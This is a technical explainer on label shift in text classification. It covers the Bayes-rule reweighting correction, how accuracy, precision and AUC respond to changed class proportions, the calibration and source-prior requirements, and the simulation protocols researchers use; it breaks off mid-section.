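# Label shift in text classification: what changed class proportions do to a classifier and how accuracy is recovered

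## What changes and what stays fixed under label shift

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. It learns from labelled examples what the texts in each class look like and how common each class is. Label shift is a change in how common the classes are between training and use, while the texts within each class still look the same. A news event can cause it, and so can the way someone put the training set together.

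Take a bank that sorts incoming customer messages with a classifier. The bank trained this router on a year of messages in which one in ten was a complaint, the rest being balance questions, address changes and the like. Then the payment system fails for a day, and for the following week four messages in ten are complaints. Suppose that complaints still read the way complaints read before, and that the other messages do too. (A real outage would probably fill the complaints with talk of failed payments, which breaks the supposition.)

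The year of training messages is the source, and the week after the outage is the target. The class prior is the share of messages in each class, which for complaints is 10% in the source and 40% in the target. The posterior is the probability the router gives that a particular message is a complaint, based on its text. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match the actual frequency of complaints. If the router is well calibrated, about 80% of the messages to which it gives a probability of 80% are complaints, and the same holds for its other probabilities.

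A confusion matrix counts how often messages of each true class receive each predicted class. Here is one for the router, with invented numbers, per 1,000 messages in each period:

| Router's decision | Complaints, before | Other messages, before | Complaints, after | Other messages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints team | 80 | 45 | 320 | 30 |
| General queue | 20 | 855 | 80 | 570 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 400 | 600 |

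The rates down the columns are the same in both periods. The router catches 80% of complaints (its recall for that class) and wrongly sends 5% of other messages to the complaints team (its false-positive rate). The shares across the rows change, as complaints made up 64% of the messages reaching the complaints team before the outage and 91% afterwards. In the general queue, missed complaints rose from about 2% of messages to about 12%.

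### The assumption, stated exactly

Write x for a text and y for its class, p for probabilities in the source and q for probabilities in the target. The joint distribution of texts and classes factors as

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y)

which amounts to drawing a message in two steps: pick a class according to the class prior, then pick a message from among those in that class. Any joint distribution factors this way, so the equation assumes nothing yet. The assumption comes with the target. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, require that q(x|y) = p(x|y) for every text and every class, so that

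q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y)

and only the class prior differs. They add that every class present in the target must also occur in the source. A router that met no fraud reports in training has no p(x|y) for fraud reports to carry over.

People often paraphrase all this as "the relation between input and label stays fixed". That is half right at best, because the relation runs in two directions. The distribution of texts given the class, p(x|y), does stay fixed. The probability of a class given the text, p(y|x), generally has to move, and Bayes' rule shows why:

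p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

With two classes, dividing the rule for one class by the rule for the other removes p(x) and leaves

p(complaint|x) / p(other|x) = [p(x|complaint) / p(x|other)] × [p(complaint) / p(other)]

Label shift changes the prior odds of a class but leaves the likelihood ratio fixed. Suppose the phrase "still waiting" appears in 30% of complaints and 5% of other messages, and is the only feature the router uses. The likelihood ratio is then 6 both before and after the outage. Before the outage, the prior odds of a complaint are 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are 6 to 9 and a message with the phrase has a 40% chance of being a complaint. After the outage, the prior odds are 4 to 6, so the posterior odds are 4 to 1 and the chance is 80%. The correct posterior has doubled, but the router still gives 40% unless it is adjusted.

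So a router that was well calibrated on the source is badly calibrated on the target, even though the router itself has not changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) makes the general point that a classifier is calibrated with respect to a particular sample, and cannot in general be well calibrated on two samples with different class priors.

The loose wording misleads careful people too. González and colleagues illustrate label shift with a digit reader trained on the digits 0 to 9 and then used on binary numbers. Here p(y|x) differs between the two settings, because for a smudged stroke that could be a 1 or a 7, the right probability of a 7 might be one half in the source but is zero in the target. González and colleagues first write that p(y|x) is the same in both, since nothing about what makes a digit a 1 has changed, but a paragraph later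 they correctly conclude the opposite.

The one exception is when the classes never overlap, so that each possible text belongs to only one class. Every correct posterior is then 0 or 1, and a new class prior cannot change it. Such a case meets the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift, as González and colleagues show with two classes of numbers drawn from separate intervals. The exception matters little in practice because a classifier works from a limited summary of the text, and in the summary the classes nearly always overlap, even if a patient human reader could separate them. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that label shift still holds after features are dropped or compressed. So p(x|y) stays fixed and p(y|x) changes when x is the summary.

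Recall and the false-positive rate don't change because the prediction depends on the true class only through the text. Lipton and colleagues state as a lemma that if texts within a class have the same distribution as before, and the classifier and its threshold are unchanged, then predictions within that class also have the same distribution as before. In a finite batch of messages, the observed rates will vary around these fixed values.

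Two kinds of table are called a "confusion matrix", and only one has this stability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) uses a matrix of conditional rates, in which each column gives the probability of each prediction for one true class. These rates do not depend on the class prior. Lipton and colleagues work mainly with joint probabilities, the share of all texts that have a given true class and a given prediction. These shares change when the class prior does, as do the raw counts in the router's table.

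### Covariate shift and changed labels

Label shift is one of several ways a target can differ from a source. González and colleagues built each kind of shift from the same large collection of Amazon reviews, using star ratings as labels, which makes the kinds easy to compare. The table follows their scheme.

| Kind of shift | Example with reviews | Class proportions | Texts within each class | Label probabilities for a given text |
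|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Positive reviews go from half of the total to four fifths | Change | Stay the same | Change |
| Covariate shift | Electronics reviews replace book reviews | May change | Change | Stay the same |
| Changed label meaning | Three-star reviews, once positive, now count as negative | Change | Change | Change |

Under covariate shift, the mix of texts changes, but a given wording is as likely as before to come with a good rating. For example, positive reviews might praise battery life instead of plot. This changes p(x|y), and a classifier's recall may well change too, even if the share of positive reviews stays the same.

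A given change may not be a clean case of covariate shift. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) point out in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that "it doesn't run" can call for one sentiment label in a software review and another in a mascara review. If the classifier sees only that phrase, the right label for the same text changes with the product. Swapping books for electronics probably causes a little of this too.

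Mistaking label shift for covariate shift can lead to wrong probabilities. Lipton and colleagues give a medical example in which a cough is the only recorded symptom. Assuming covariate shift means that the probability of pneumonia given a cough stays the same during an epidemic, when it might rise a great deal. The bank would make the same mistake if it kept the 40% figure for "still waiting" after the outage.

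A change in what the labels mean, which most of the literature calls concept shift, can happen without any change in the texts. Suppose the cut-off for a positive review moves from between two and three stars to between three and four. Three-star reviews then move from the positive class to the negative class. This lowers the share of positive reviews, as label shift can, but it also changes p(x|y) for both classes. A change in p(y) is therefore not enough to establish label shift. Adjusting for the new proportions won't repair the classifier here, because what it learned about three-star reviews is now wrong and it needs new labelled examples.

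### When label shift is plausible for text

The assumption is most natural where the class causes the text. For example, a customer writes an angry review because they are angry, and the proportion of angry customers can change without changing how angry customers write. Predicting the class from the text then means inferring a cause from its effect, which researchers call anticausal learning. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) sort common language tasks by causal direction and class both review sentiment and guessing an author's attributes from their writing as anticausal. They treat the independence of the cause and the mechanism that produces its effect as an approximation that can fail in practice.

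Some reviewers form an opinion and then justify it, while others write out the good and bad points and then decide on the stars. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to infer which came first from the reviews alone. They scored the sentiment of each sentence in reviews of at least five sentences. If the star rating was closer to the average over all sentences, they took the text to have come first. If it was closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one, they took the opinion to have come first, because psychologists have found that peaks and endings dominate how people remember an experience. By this measure, the opinion came first in 44% of Yelp reviews, 46% of Amazon reviews and 61% of app reviews. The evidence is indirect, because the rule puts every review in one group or the other and nobody asked the reviewers, but it is reason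 enough to check whether label shift holds in review data.

Other labels on the same reviews fit the assumption less well. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, contrast star ratings, which they model as a cause of the text, with "helpful" votes, which other users cast after reading it. If those users started voting more freely, more reviews would count as helpful, but the added ones would be middling reviews that previously got too few votes. The texts within the class would therefore change along with its size.

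The bank's routing task could be either causal or anticausal. Jin and colleagues classify intent detection as anticausal when the writer declares the intent before writing, and as causal when someone else annotates the text. If the customer picks "complaint" from a menu and then types, label shift is a reasonable starting point. If a clerk reads each message and applies a rulebook, it is more natural to assume that the rulebook stays fixed, which is the covariate shift assumption. Even then, the clerk's label may track an intention the customer had before writing, in which case label shift could hold well enough to use.

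An older debate about evaluating classifiers depended on the same distinction. An ROC curve plots a classifier's recall against its false-positive rate at every threshold, and it is appealing because it should stay the same when class proportions change. Webb and Ting objected that it often would not. Fawcett and Flach (2005) argued in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* that the objection applies mainly to one of two general types of domain, and that the curve can be expected to hold in the other. González and colleagues credit Fawcett and Flach with dividing problems into those where the text (or other input) causes the class and those where the class causes the text.

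According to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), label shift arises more often from training data in which a rare class is over-represented than from a real change in the population. For example, a moderation team creates label shift when it trains a classifier on equal numbers of abusive and ordinary comments and then deploys it on a site where abuse is rare. If the team drew its examples at random within each class from the site's own traffic, p(x|y) is the same in training and deployment by construction, so no causal argument is needed.

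### One name for two problems

Label shift has no single agreed name. The term "prior probability shift" appears to come from the machine-learning researcher Amos Storkey, according to *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation* (2024). González and colleagues list "target shift", "prior shift", "global drift", "class-prior change", "class-distribution shift" and "distribution drift" as other names for it. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that medical researchers also use "prevalence shift". The many names make papers harder to search for but cause no other problems.

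The reverse problem, using one name for two different things, is worse. Hupkes and colleagues, whose review classifies 449 papers on generalisation, define "label shift" as a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same. The moved star cut-off is an example, and they acknowledge that others call this concept shift. Their scheme factors the joint distribution only as p(x) p(y|x), so it has no separate category for a change in class proportions with p(x|y) held constant. The bank's outage changes both p(x) and p(y|x), so it would count as "full shift" in their scheme.

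The two kinds of shift therefore have different remedies. For what they call label shift, Hupkes and colleagues describe training further on the new data or adding a marker to the input that identifies the domain or task. A bank whose share of complaints has changed needs neither if it knows the new share. Readers can tell which kind of "label shift" a paper means by checking which distribution its definition holds equal between source and target. That distribution is p(x|y) if the class proportions have changed, and p(x) if the labels have changed their meaning.

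## How changed class proportions cost accuracy, and the exact correction when they are known

The bank's router sorted 93.5% of messages correctly before the outage and 89.0% in the week after it. Its recall was the same in both periods, 80% for complaints and 95% for other messages. Accuracy is an average of these recalls, weighted by how common each class is: 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 95% before the outage, and 0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 95% after it. For any classifier that nobody retrains or adjusts,

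accuracy on the target = Σ q(y) × recall(y)

where the sum runs over the classes. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, writes accuracy as the correct predictions for each class, added up and divided by the size of the dataset, and concludes that the figure is tied to the class proportions of that dataset.

Under label shift the recalls stay fixed, so accuracy is a linear function of the class proportions. With two classes, the slope is the difference between the two recalls. Each 10-point rise in the share of complaints lowers the router's accuracy by 1.5 points. A classifier with the same recall for every class would have the same accuracy at any proportions.

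### A worked example

Suppose a sentiment classifier reduces each review to a single score, s. Within each class, the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative reviews. The training reviews are 90% positive, and the classifier has learned this proportion and both distributions perfectly.

For these distributions, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is simply 2s. Adding the log of the prior odds gives the log of the posterior odds:

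log-odds of positive = 2s + log(0.9/0.1) = 2s + 2.20

The classifier picks the more probable class, so it labels a review positive when s is above −1.10. This threshold is below the average negative review's score, so the classifier labels more than half of negative reviews positive. Recall is 98.2% for positive reviews and 46.1% for negative ones. Accuracy on the source is 0.9 × 98.2% + 0.1 × 46.1%, or 93.0%.

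Missing this many negative reviews maximizes accuracy at these proportions. A score of −0.5 is 2.7 times as likely from a negative review as from a positive one, but positive reviews are nine times as common, so a review with that score is positive 77% of the time.

Now the company uses the classifier on a new product, where half of the reviews are negative. The classifier and its recalls are unchanged, but accuracy is now the plain average of the recalls, 72.1%, which is 21 points lower than before.

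### The reweighting formula

If the company knows the new proportions, it can correct the posteriors without retraining. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction by writing Bayes' rule once for the source and once for the target:

p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y)

q(x|y) = q(y|x) q(x) / q(y)

Under label shift the left-hand sides are equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and solving for the target posterior gives

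q(y|x) = [p(x) / q(x)] × [q(y) / p(y)] × p(y|x)

The first factor is the same for every class, so it cancels when the posteriors for a text are scaled to sum to 1. The correction is therefore to multiply each posterior by the ratio of that class's target prior to its source prior, then divide each result by their total.

A score of 0 is equally likely under either class, so a review with that score has a source posterior of 0.90 for positive, the same as the class prior. The weights are 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, for the positive class and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for the negative class. Multiplying each class's posterior by its weight gives 0.90 × 0.56 = 0.50 and 0.10 × 5 = 0.50. These already sum to 1, so the corrected posterior is 0.50. For the review with a score of −0.5, the correction lowers the posterior from 0.77 to 0.27, which changes the predicted label from positive to negative.

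On the log-odds scale, the correction adds the same constant for every text:

corrected log-odds = source log-odds + log[q(positive)/q(negative)] − log[p(positive)/p(negative)]

In the example, the constant is −2.20, which cancels the +2.20 from the training data and moves the threshold on the score from −1.10 to 0. The company could get the same labels by leaving the posteriors unchanged and calling a review positive only if its source posterior is above 0.90. Correcting the posteriors is usually better because it also makes the probabilities right for the target.

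With more than two classes, each class gets its own constant, log q(y) − log p(y). For neural networks, *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) describes adding this constant to each class's raw score (its logit) before the network converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers who study rare classes call such methods logit adjustment. One could instead retrain the classifier on a sample that matches the target, but Sipka and colleagues note that every new class prior would require retraining again.

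Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves the two-class formula as a theorem and combines it with unequal costs of error. These costs determine how probable a class must be before it is worth acting on. In Elkan's example, a bank may rationally refuse a large card payment even when it is probably legitimate. The company should therefore correct the posteriors first, then apply the threshold its costs imply. A threshold tuned by hand on source data would mix the costs with the old class prior.

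### How much of the loss comes back

With the threshold at 0, accuracy and the recall for each class are all 84.1%. The correction changes the labels of reviews with scores between −1.10 and 0. These include 38.1% of the negative reviews, which the classifier now gets right, and 14.1% of the positive ones, which it now gets wrong. With equal numbers in each class, accuracy rises by 12 points.

The corrected classifier picks the more probable class for every review, so no other use of the score could be more accurate at these proportions. Only 12 of the 21 lost points can therefore be recovered. The other 9 are lost because the problem is harder with equal classes. When nine reviews in ten were positive, the class prior settled most of the doubtful cases, but with equal classes it favors neither class.

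Drummond and Holte, in *Severe Class Imbalance*, argue that noise limits how low any classifier's error rate can go, and that a useful classifier must clearly beat a trivial rule such as always choosing the majority class. The sentiment classifier beats that rule by only 3 points on the source but by 34 points on the balanced target after correction, even though its accuracy is lower there.

| Positive reviews in the target | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction | Always choosing the majority class |
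|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 90% |
| 70% | 82.6% | 86.1% | 70% |
| 50% | 72.1% | 84.1% | 50% |
| 30% | 61.7% | 86.1% | 70% |
| 10% | 51.3% | 93.0% | 90% |

How much accuracy the correction recovers depends on the new class proportions. If only 10% of reviews are positive, the problem is the original with the two classes swapped and is exactly as hard, so the correction recovers all 42 lost points. Without the correction, the classifier is far less accurate than always answering "negative".

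A classifier's accuracy can also stay the same when class proportions change, yet be lower than it could be. Suppose the company had trained on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The threshold would be 0, and accuracy would be 84.1% at any class proportions. If the target were 90% positive, 93.0% would be possible, but a team monitoring accuracy would see no drop. Saerens and colleagues found this with a neural network trained on two equally common classes of artificial data. As they varied the share of one class in the test data from 10% to 90%, unadjusted accuracy stayed between 87.0% and 90.4%. Correcting with the true proportions raised it from 90.1% to 94.0% at one end and from 88.5% to 92.0% at the other, and made no difference at 50%.

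The gains also depend on how far apart the classes are. If the average scores in the example were +2 and −2, accuracy would fall from 98.8% to 96.1% on the balanced target, and the correction would bring it back to 97.7%. The loss is under 3 points because few reviews have scores ambiguous enough for the class prior to decide their label. Saerens and colleagues saw the same contrast in three medical datasets when they trained on equal classes and tested with one class at 20%. Correcting with the true proportions raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% for diabetes and from 68.0% to 79.1% for liver disorders. For breast cancer, where the uncorrected network was already 91.3% accurate, it rose only to 92.6%.

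Other experiments fall at both ends of this range. In *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026), changing the training proportions alone moved accuracy on a balanced test set by less than 0.3 points on average, whereas adding noise to the inputs lowered it by about 20 points. In *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on data where some classes were much rarer than others. When they tested on classes in equal proportions, accuracy dropped significantly and calibration error rose.

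### Precision, and other measures that move

Precision is the share of flagged texts that really belong to the class, and it can collapse while accuracy barely changes. Suppose a moderation filter catches 90% of abusive comments and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 comments, with two different shares of abuse, it would produce these results:

| | 10% abusive | 1% abusive |
|---|---|---|
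| Abusive comments flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Ordinary comments flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 95.0% |

Moderators used to read mostly abuse and now read mostly ordinary comments, although the filter works as well as before on each kind. The odds that a flagged comment is abusive equal the prior odds times the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate, which is 18 here. The prior odds fall from 1:9 to 1:99, so the odds for a flagged comment fall from 2 to about 0.18.

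In *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs*, Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models on two samples from one collection of Danish social media posts. One sample had equal numbers of offensive and other posts, and the other had the natural share of about 13% offensive. One model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, was used without further training and asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. Its recall for offensive posts was 60% on both samples, but its precision was 66% on the balanced sample and 22% on the natural one. The change in proportions alone predicts this drop. A precision of 66% with equal classes means odds of 1.94 that a flagged post is offensive, and multiplying by 13/87 gives odds of 0.29, or a precision of 22%.

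The close agreement is partly due to luck. Each sample had only about 43 offensive posts, and for other pairings of model and prompt, recall differed between the samples by as much as 31 points.

The same calculation changes how to read the main comparison in the Danish study, which uses F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The best F1 after further training was 0.84 on balanced data and 0.62 at natural proportions. Adl Zarabi and colleagues take the gap as a sign that class imbalance is still an open challenge. The best balanced result had a recall of 86% and a false-positive rate of about 19%, calculated from its precision. A classifier with those rates would have an F1 of 0.55 on data that is 13% offensive. The fall to 0.62 is therefore smaller than the change in proportions alone would cause, and it is not evidence that training on skewed data produced a worse model.

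Macro recall, the average of the class recalls, does not depend on class proportions. Opitz shows that it equals the accuracy the classifier would have if every class were equally common. Macro precision and macro F1 do depend on the proportions, though researchers often choose them to treat all classes equally.

Correcting for the true proportions maximises accuracy but can lower macro recall. If the company's classifier had trained on equal classes and moved to a target that was 90% positive, the correction would raise accuracy from 84.1% to 93.0% and reduce macro recall from 84.1% to 72.1%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also reports a correction under heavy shift that raised accuracy and average precision, while average recall fell well below that of the unadjusted classifier. The paper concludes that current methods for adapting classifiers to new proportions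 do not improve performance consistently. Some of that inconsistency comes from judging a correction designed for accuracy by a different measure. A team that cares about macro recall should reweight to equal class proportions, whatever the real ones are.

### Ranking within a binary task

In a two-class task, the correction adds the same constant to every text's log-odds, so it never changes the order of the texts. Moderators who read comments from most to least suspicious until their time runs out therefore don't need to reorder the queue when the share of abuse changes. They will find fewer abusive comments near the top when abuse is rarer, and reweighting cannot change that.

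The same is true of AUC, the probability that a random text from one class scores higher than a random text from the other. In the sentiment example, AUC is 92.1% before the shift, after the shift and after the correction. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends judging document classifiers by AUC or by the average error rate over the classes when the target proportions are unknown.

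With three or more classes, the correction can change the order of messages ranked by their probability of belonging to a class. Suppose the bank trained its classifier on equal numbers of complaints, balance questions and address changes. The classifier gives message A a 50% chance of being a complaint and 50% of being a balance question. It gives message B a 40% chance of being a complaint and 60% of being an address change. In the target data, complaints are still a third of messages, but balance questions are now half and address changes a sixth. After correction, the chance of being a complaint is 40% for A and 57% for B, so B now ranks above A even though complaints are as common as before.

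A false-positive rate can also change when "everything else" is a mixture of classes and the proportions of that mixture change. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives an example with classes A, B and C, each with a recall of 75%, where the classifier sometimes mistakes C for A but never mistakes B for A. When C grows at the expense of B and the share of A stays at one half, the false-positive rate for A rises from 12.5% to about 18.8%. Accuracy stays at 75% because the recalls are all equal. The bank's false-positive rate stays at 5% only if the mix of its other messages, such as balance questions and address changes, stays the same.

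### A wrong prior and a poorly learned class

Skewed training data can harm a classifier in two ways, and reweighting repairs only the first. The classifier may learn a class prior that is wrong for the target, and it may have too few examples of the rare class to learn from. The sentiment example has only the first problem, because its classifier uses the exact score distributions of both classes. If a real classifier is trained on 1,000 reviews and only 100 are negative, those 100 may not include some common ways of complaining.

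Reweighting cannot separate two texts that the classifier scores alike. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) makes this point about logit adjustment after training, which moves the decision boundary without changing what the network has learned about the inputs. According to *Beyond Logit Adjustment* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a fixed constant per class is enough when every input needs the same correction. This condition holds exactly under label shift if the source posteriors are correct. It fails if a classifier underrates the rare class for some texts and overrates it for others. A classifier might, for example, miss sarcastic complaints but treat every mention of a refund as negative. Raising the negative class's score would catch more of the sarcastic complaints but also mislabel more texts from satisfied customers who got their refunds.

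*MASH-Bench* (2026) reports an extreme case in its test of classifiers that assess the risk of mass shootings using data from several sources. On one source, precision and recall for the highest-risk class were both zero, and reweighting with that source's true class proportions left them at zero in all five training runs. On another source, where the classifier had learned something useful, the same correction raised precision from 25% to 37% and lowered recall from 34% to 25%. The cases within each class may also differ between sources, so this is not a pure test of label shift.

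Experiments on text show that the two harms can come apart:

- **More common-class texts can help the rare class.** *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) deals with sentiment towards particular people or things. F1 for the rare negative class could improve when the training set gained neutral and positive texts and the negative ones stayed the same. The proportions became more skewed, but the added texts covered more targets and contexts.
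- **Balancing a training set of fixed size may gain nothing.** In *Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents* (2025), five versions of the BERT language model learned to sort queries into 21 categories. One training set had 500 queries per category, and another of the same total size kept the original skew. Accuracy and macro F1 were similar. The skewed set consistently gave a larger area under the precision-recall curve, which suggests that it taught the models to rank queries better.
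- **Copying rare texts can recover a lot of recall.** *Extrapolated Markov Chain Oversampling Method for Imbalanced Text Classification* (2025) tested ways of adding rare-category examples, including on HuffPost headlines. Average recall for very rare categories was 3.1% with no treatment, 20.7% after duplicating the rare headlines and 28.7% after adding artificially generated ones.

Duplicating a headline adds no new wording, so that gain probably comes from shifting the balance between classes, which reweighting could also do. The further gain from generated headlines might mean that the classifier learned the rare categories better, or just that it assigned them more often. Recall alone is not enough to determine which, because a lower threshold also raises recall. But a lower threshold reduces precision, whereas better learning can raise both. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell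 Foundation Models* (2026) uses this distinction to compare training methods on cell data. Logit adjustment raised recall for rare cell types but had the lowest precision of the six methods, while a loss function that gave rare classes more weight improved both.

The Danish study also compared training on balanced and skewed data, with about the same number of offensive posts in each training set. When tested at natural proportions, the models trained on balanced data did better in 61% of cases. The reason is unclear, because the scoring program treated any answer it could not parse as "not offensive", so some of the worst results may come from badly formatted answers.

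A correction can also be too strong for rare labels. *AutoTail-BSFGM* (2026), a paper on classifying Chinese scholarly texts, describes this risk where rare and common labels share terminology. Its method adjusts only some of the rare labels, and only if the data are skewed enough.

A team with a two-class classifier can check which problem it has by measuring AUC on validation data with the source proportions. Reweighting cannot change AUC, so a low value means the classifier needs better features or more varied examples.

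### What the correction needs

The formula is exact only if the source posteriors are calibrated. Suppose the sentiment classifier were overconfident and doubled all its log-odds. It would still choose the same labels on the source, so measuring its accuracy there would not reveal the problem. But subtracting 2.20 would move the threshold only halfway, to −0.55, and accuracy on the balanced target would be 80.7% instead of 84.1%.

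Naive Bayes, a classifier that treats words as independent within each class, tends to have this problem. Elkan notes that it ranks examples well but its probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1. He suggests finding the threshold by trial on data. The medical results above probably include some miscalibration too. One class made up 80% of the test data, so always choosing it would have been 80% accurate, better than the corrected networks on diabetes (78.3%) and liver disorders (79.1%). With correct posteriors, the corrected classifier would do at least as well as that rule on average.

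**The true source prior.** The source prior in the formula has to match the class proportions the classifier was effectively trained on, which resampling or weighting can make different from those in the collected data. Suppose the company collected reviews that were 90% positive but discarded positive ones until the classes were equal. The classifier's posteriors would then already suit a balanced target. Entering 90% as the source prior would raise the threshold to +1.10 and lower accuracy to 72.1%, the same as with no correction in the original example.

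Class weights can have the same effect. One classifier in *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection* (2026) trains on hotel reviews, 10% of them fake, and penalises errors on the fake ones about nine times as heavily. In principle this makes its source prior for fake reviews about 50%.

The effect in practice varies with the model and the method. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) measured it for ensembles of decision trees, on data other than text. Randomly discarding common-class examples raised expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, from 0.052 to 0.186. Duplicating rare examples raised it only to 0.064, and class weights to 0.058. Working out the source prior from the resampling ratio alone is therefore risky.

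A safer way is to recalibrate on validation data that has the original source proportions and use those proportions as the source prior. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) show that temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by one number, can leave the average predicted share of a class different from its true share. Adding an offset for each class largely removes this bias. They set the source prior to the average recalibrated prediction on the validation data, so that it agrees with the posteriors even if some bias remains. With two classes, their recalibration method is the same as the older Platt scaling. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of a model trained with artificial examples of the rare class from 0.061 to 0.021, with almost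 no loss of AUC.

**Every class must be present in training.** If a class is missing from the source, as fraud reports are in the router's case, its source prior is zero and the weight q(y)/p(y) is undefined. Very rare classes are also a problem because their weights can become large. A class that grows from 0.1% of texts to 10% has a weight of 100, which magnifies small errors in its posterior.

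The formula also needs the target proportions, but a rough figure can be good enough. If the company believed that 70% of the new reviews were positive when the true share was 50%, it would set the threshold at −0.42. This would raise accuracy to 82.0%, recovering 10 of the 12 points available.

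## How researchers simulate label shift in text data

When class proportions change in deployment, usually nobody knows the new proportions exactly, and the texts may have changed too. Researchers therefore create label shift from a labelled corpus, such as the IMDB film reviews or Amazon product reviews. They choose target proportions and draw texts at random from each class to match them. For example, a researcher could draw 1,000 positive and 4,000 negative reviews from a test set with 5,000 of each to get a sample that is 20% positive.

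Because researchers draw documents at random within each class, p(x|y) is the same in the sample as in the corpus, apart from sampling noise. They also know the true class proportions, so they can check an estimate of them or compare a correction with the best possible one.

Lipton and colleagues split the corpus into training, validation and test sets before resampling within each. Resampling first could put copies of the same review in both the training set and the test set.

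### Choosing the target proportions

The simplest way to simulate label shift is to give the test set one fixed class ratio that differs from the training set's. Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018), in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, trained ten neural networks on equal numbers of positive and negative IMDB reviews. They kept the validation set balanced too, but drew 10,000 test reviews with two negative reviews for every positive one. They resampled both sets three times for each network, which gave 30 runs.

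The researchers wanted to know which reviews a classifier should decline to label. They measured recall for positive reviews, with the threshold set so that the classifier got 99% of negative reviews right. When it labelled every review, recall was 35.7% with or without a correction for the new class proportions, because the correction does not change how a two-class classifier ranks texts. When it declined 30% of reviews, recall was 62.3% without the correction and 70.7% with it. The correction helped here because their method uses the classifier's probabilities to choose which reviews to decline. With an older method, which tunes its thresholds on the validation set, the correction lowered recall from 69.8% to 58.7%, though it helped when the classifier declined only 15% of reviews.

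To cover the whole range of class proportions, researchers test on a grid of them, a method called the artificial-prevalence protocol. It comes from work on quantification, the task of estimating the class proportions of a set of unlabelled texts. Moreo, Francisco and Sebastiani (2022), in *Multi-Label Quantification*, list its four inputs: a pool of test texts, a sample size, a grid of proportions and the number of samples to draw at each point. With two classes and steps of 5 percentage points, the grid has 21 points, from 0% to 100% positive, so drawing 100 samples at each makes 2,100 test sets.

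The grid quickly becomes too large as classes are added. With n classes and steps of 1/P, the number of points is the binomial coefficient "P + n − 1 choose n − 1". For steps of 5 percentage points (P = 20), *A Detailed Overview of LeQua@CLEF 2022* (Esuli, Moreo and colleagues, 2022) gives 231 points for three classes, 10,626 for five and about 10 million for ten.

They therefore draw proportions at random instead, with every possible set equally likely. For three classes, one can pick two random points between 0 and 1 and use the lengths of the three pieces as the class shares. (Picking three random numbers and dividing each by their total looks equivalent, but it favors nearly equal shares.)

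Drawing class proportions uniformly at random rarely produces extreme shifts when there are many classes. With 28 classes, the largest class averages 14% of the sample, and the chance that any class exceeds half is about one in five million. Such a test therefore provides little evidence of how a classifier performs when one class makes up most of the sample.

Dirichlet draws let the researcher set how uneven the proportions are. The Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over sets of proportions. In its symmetric form it has one parameter, the concentration alpha, and a density proportional to

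q(1)^(α−1) × q(2)^(α−1) × … × q(n)^(α−1)

where q(1) to q(n) are the class shares. If alpha is 1, every exponent is zero and all sets of proportions are equally likely, so these are the uniform draws again. A larger alpha favors nearly equal shares, and a smaller one favors shares close to 0 or 1. For three sentiment classes (negative, neutral and positive), the draws look like this:

| Alpha | Average share of the largest, middle and smallest class | Draws in which one class exceeds 90% |
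|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42%, 33%, 25% | Almost none |
| 1 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 89%, 10%, 1% | 66% |

Which class is largest varies from draw to draw.

A large alpha means a small shift only if the source classes are about equally common. Suppose the source is 60% neutral, 30% positive and 10% negative. With alpha at 10, the drawn class proportions cluster around one third each, so nearly every draw is far from the source proportions.

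Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, avoid this by centring the draws on the source prior. They set each class's parameter to alpha times the number of classes times the class's source share. In the example, an alpha of 10 gives parameters of 18, 9 and 3. The neutral share averages 60% at any alpha, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points when alpha is 10, 24 when it is 1 and 43 when it is 0.1. They then pick each text's class at random using the drawn proportions, so the shares in a sample differ slightly from the target.

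Lipton and colleagues also describe two ways to change a single class:

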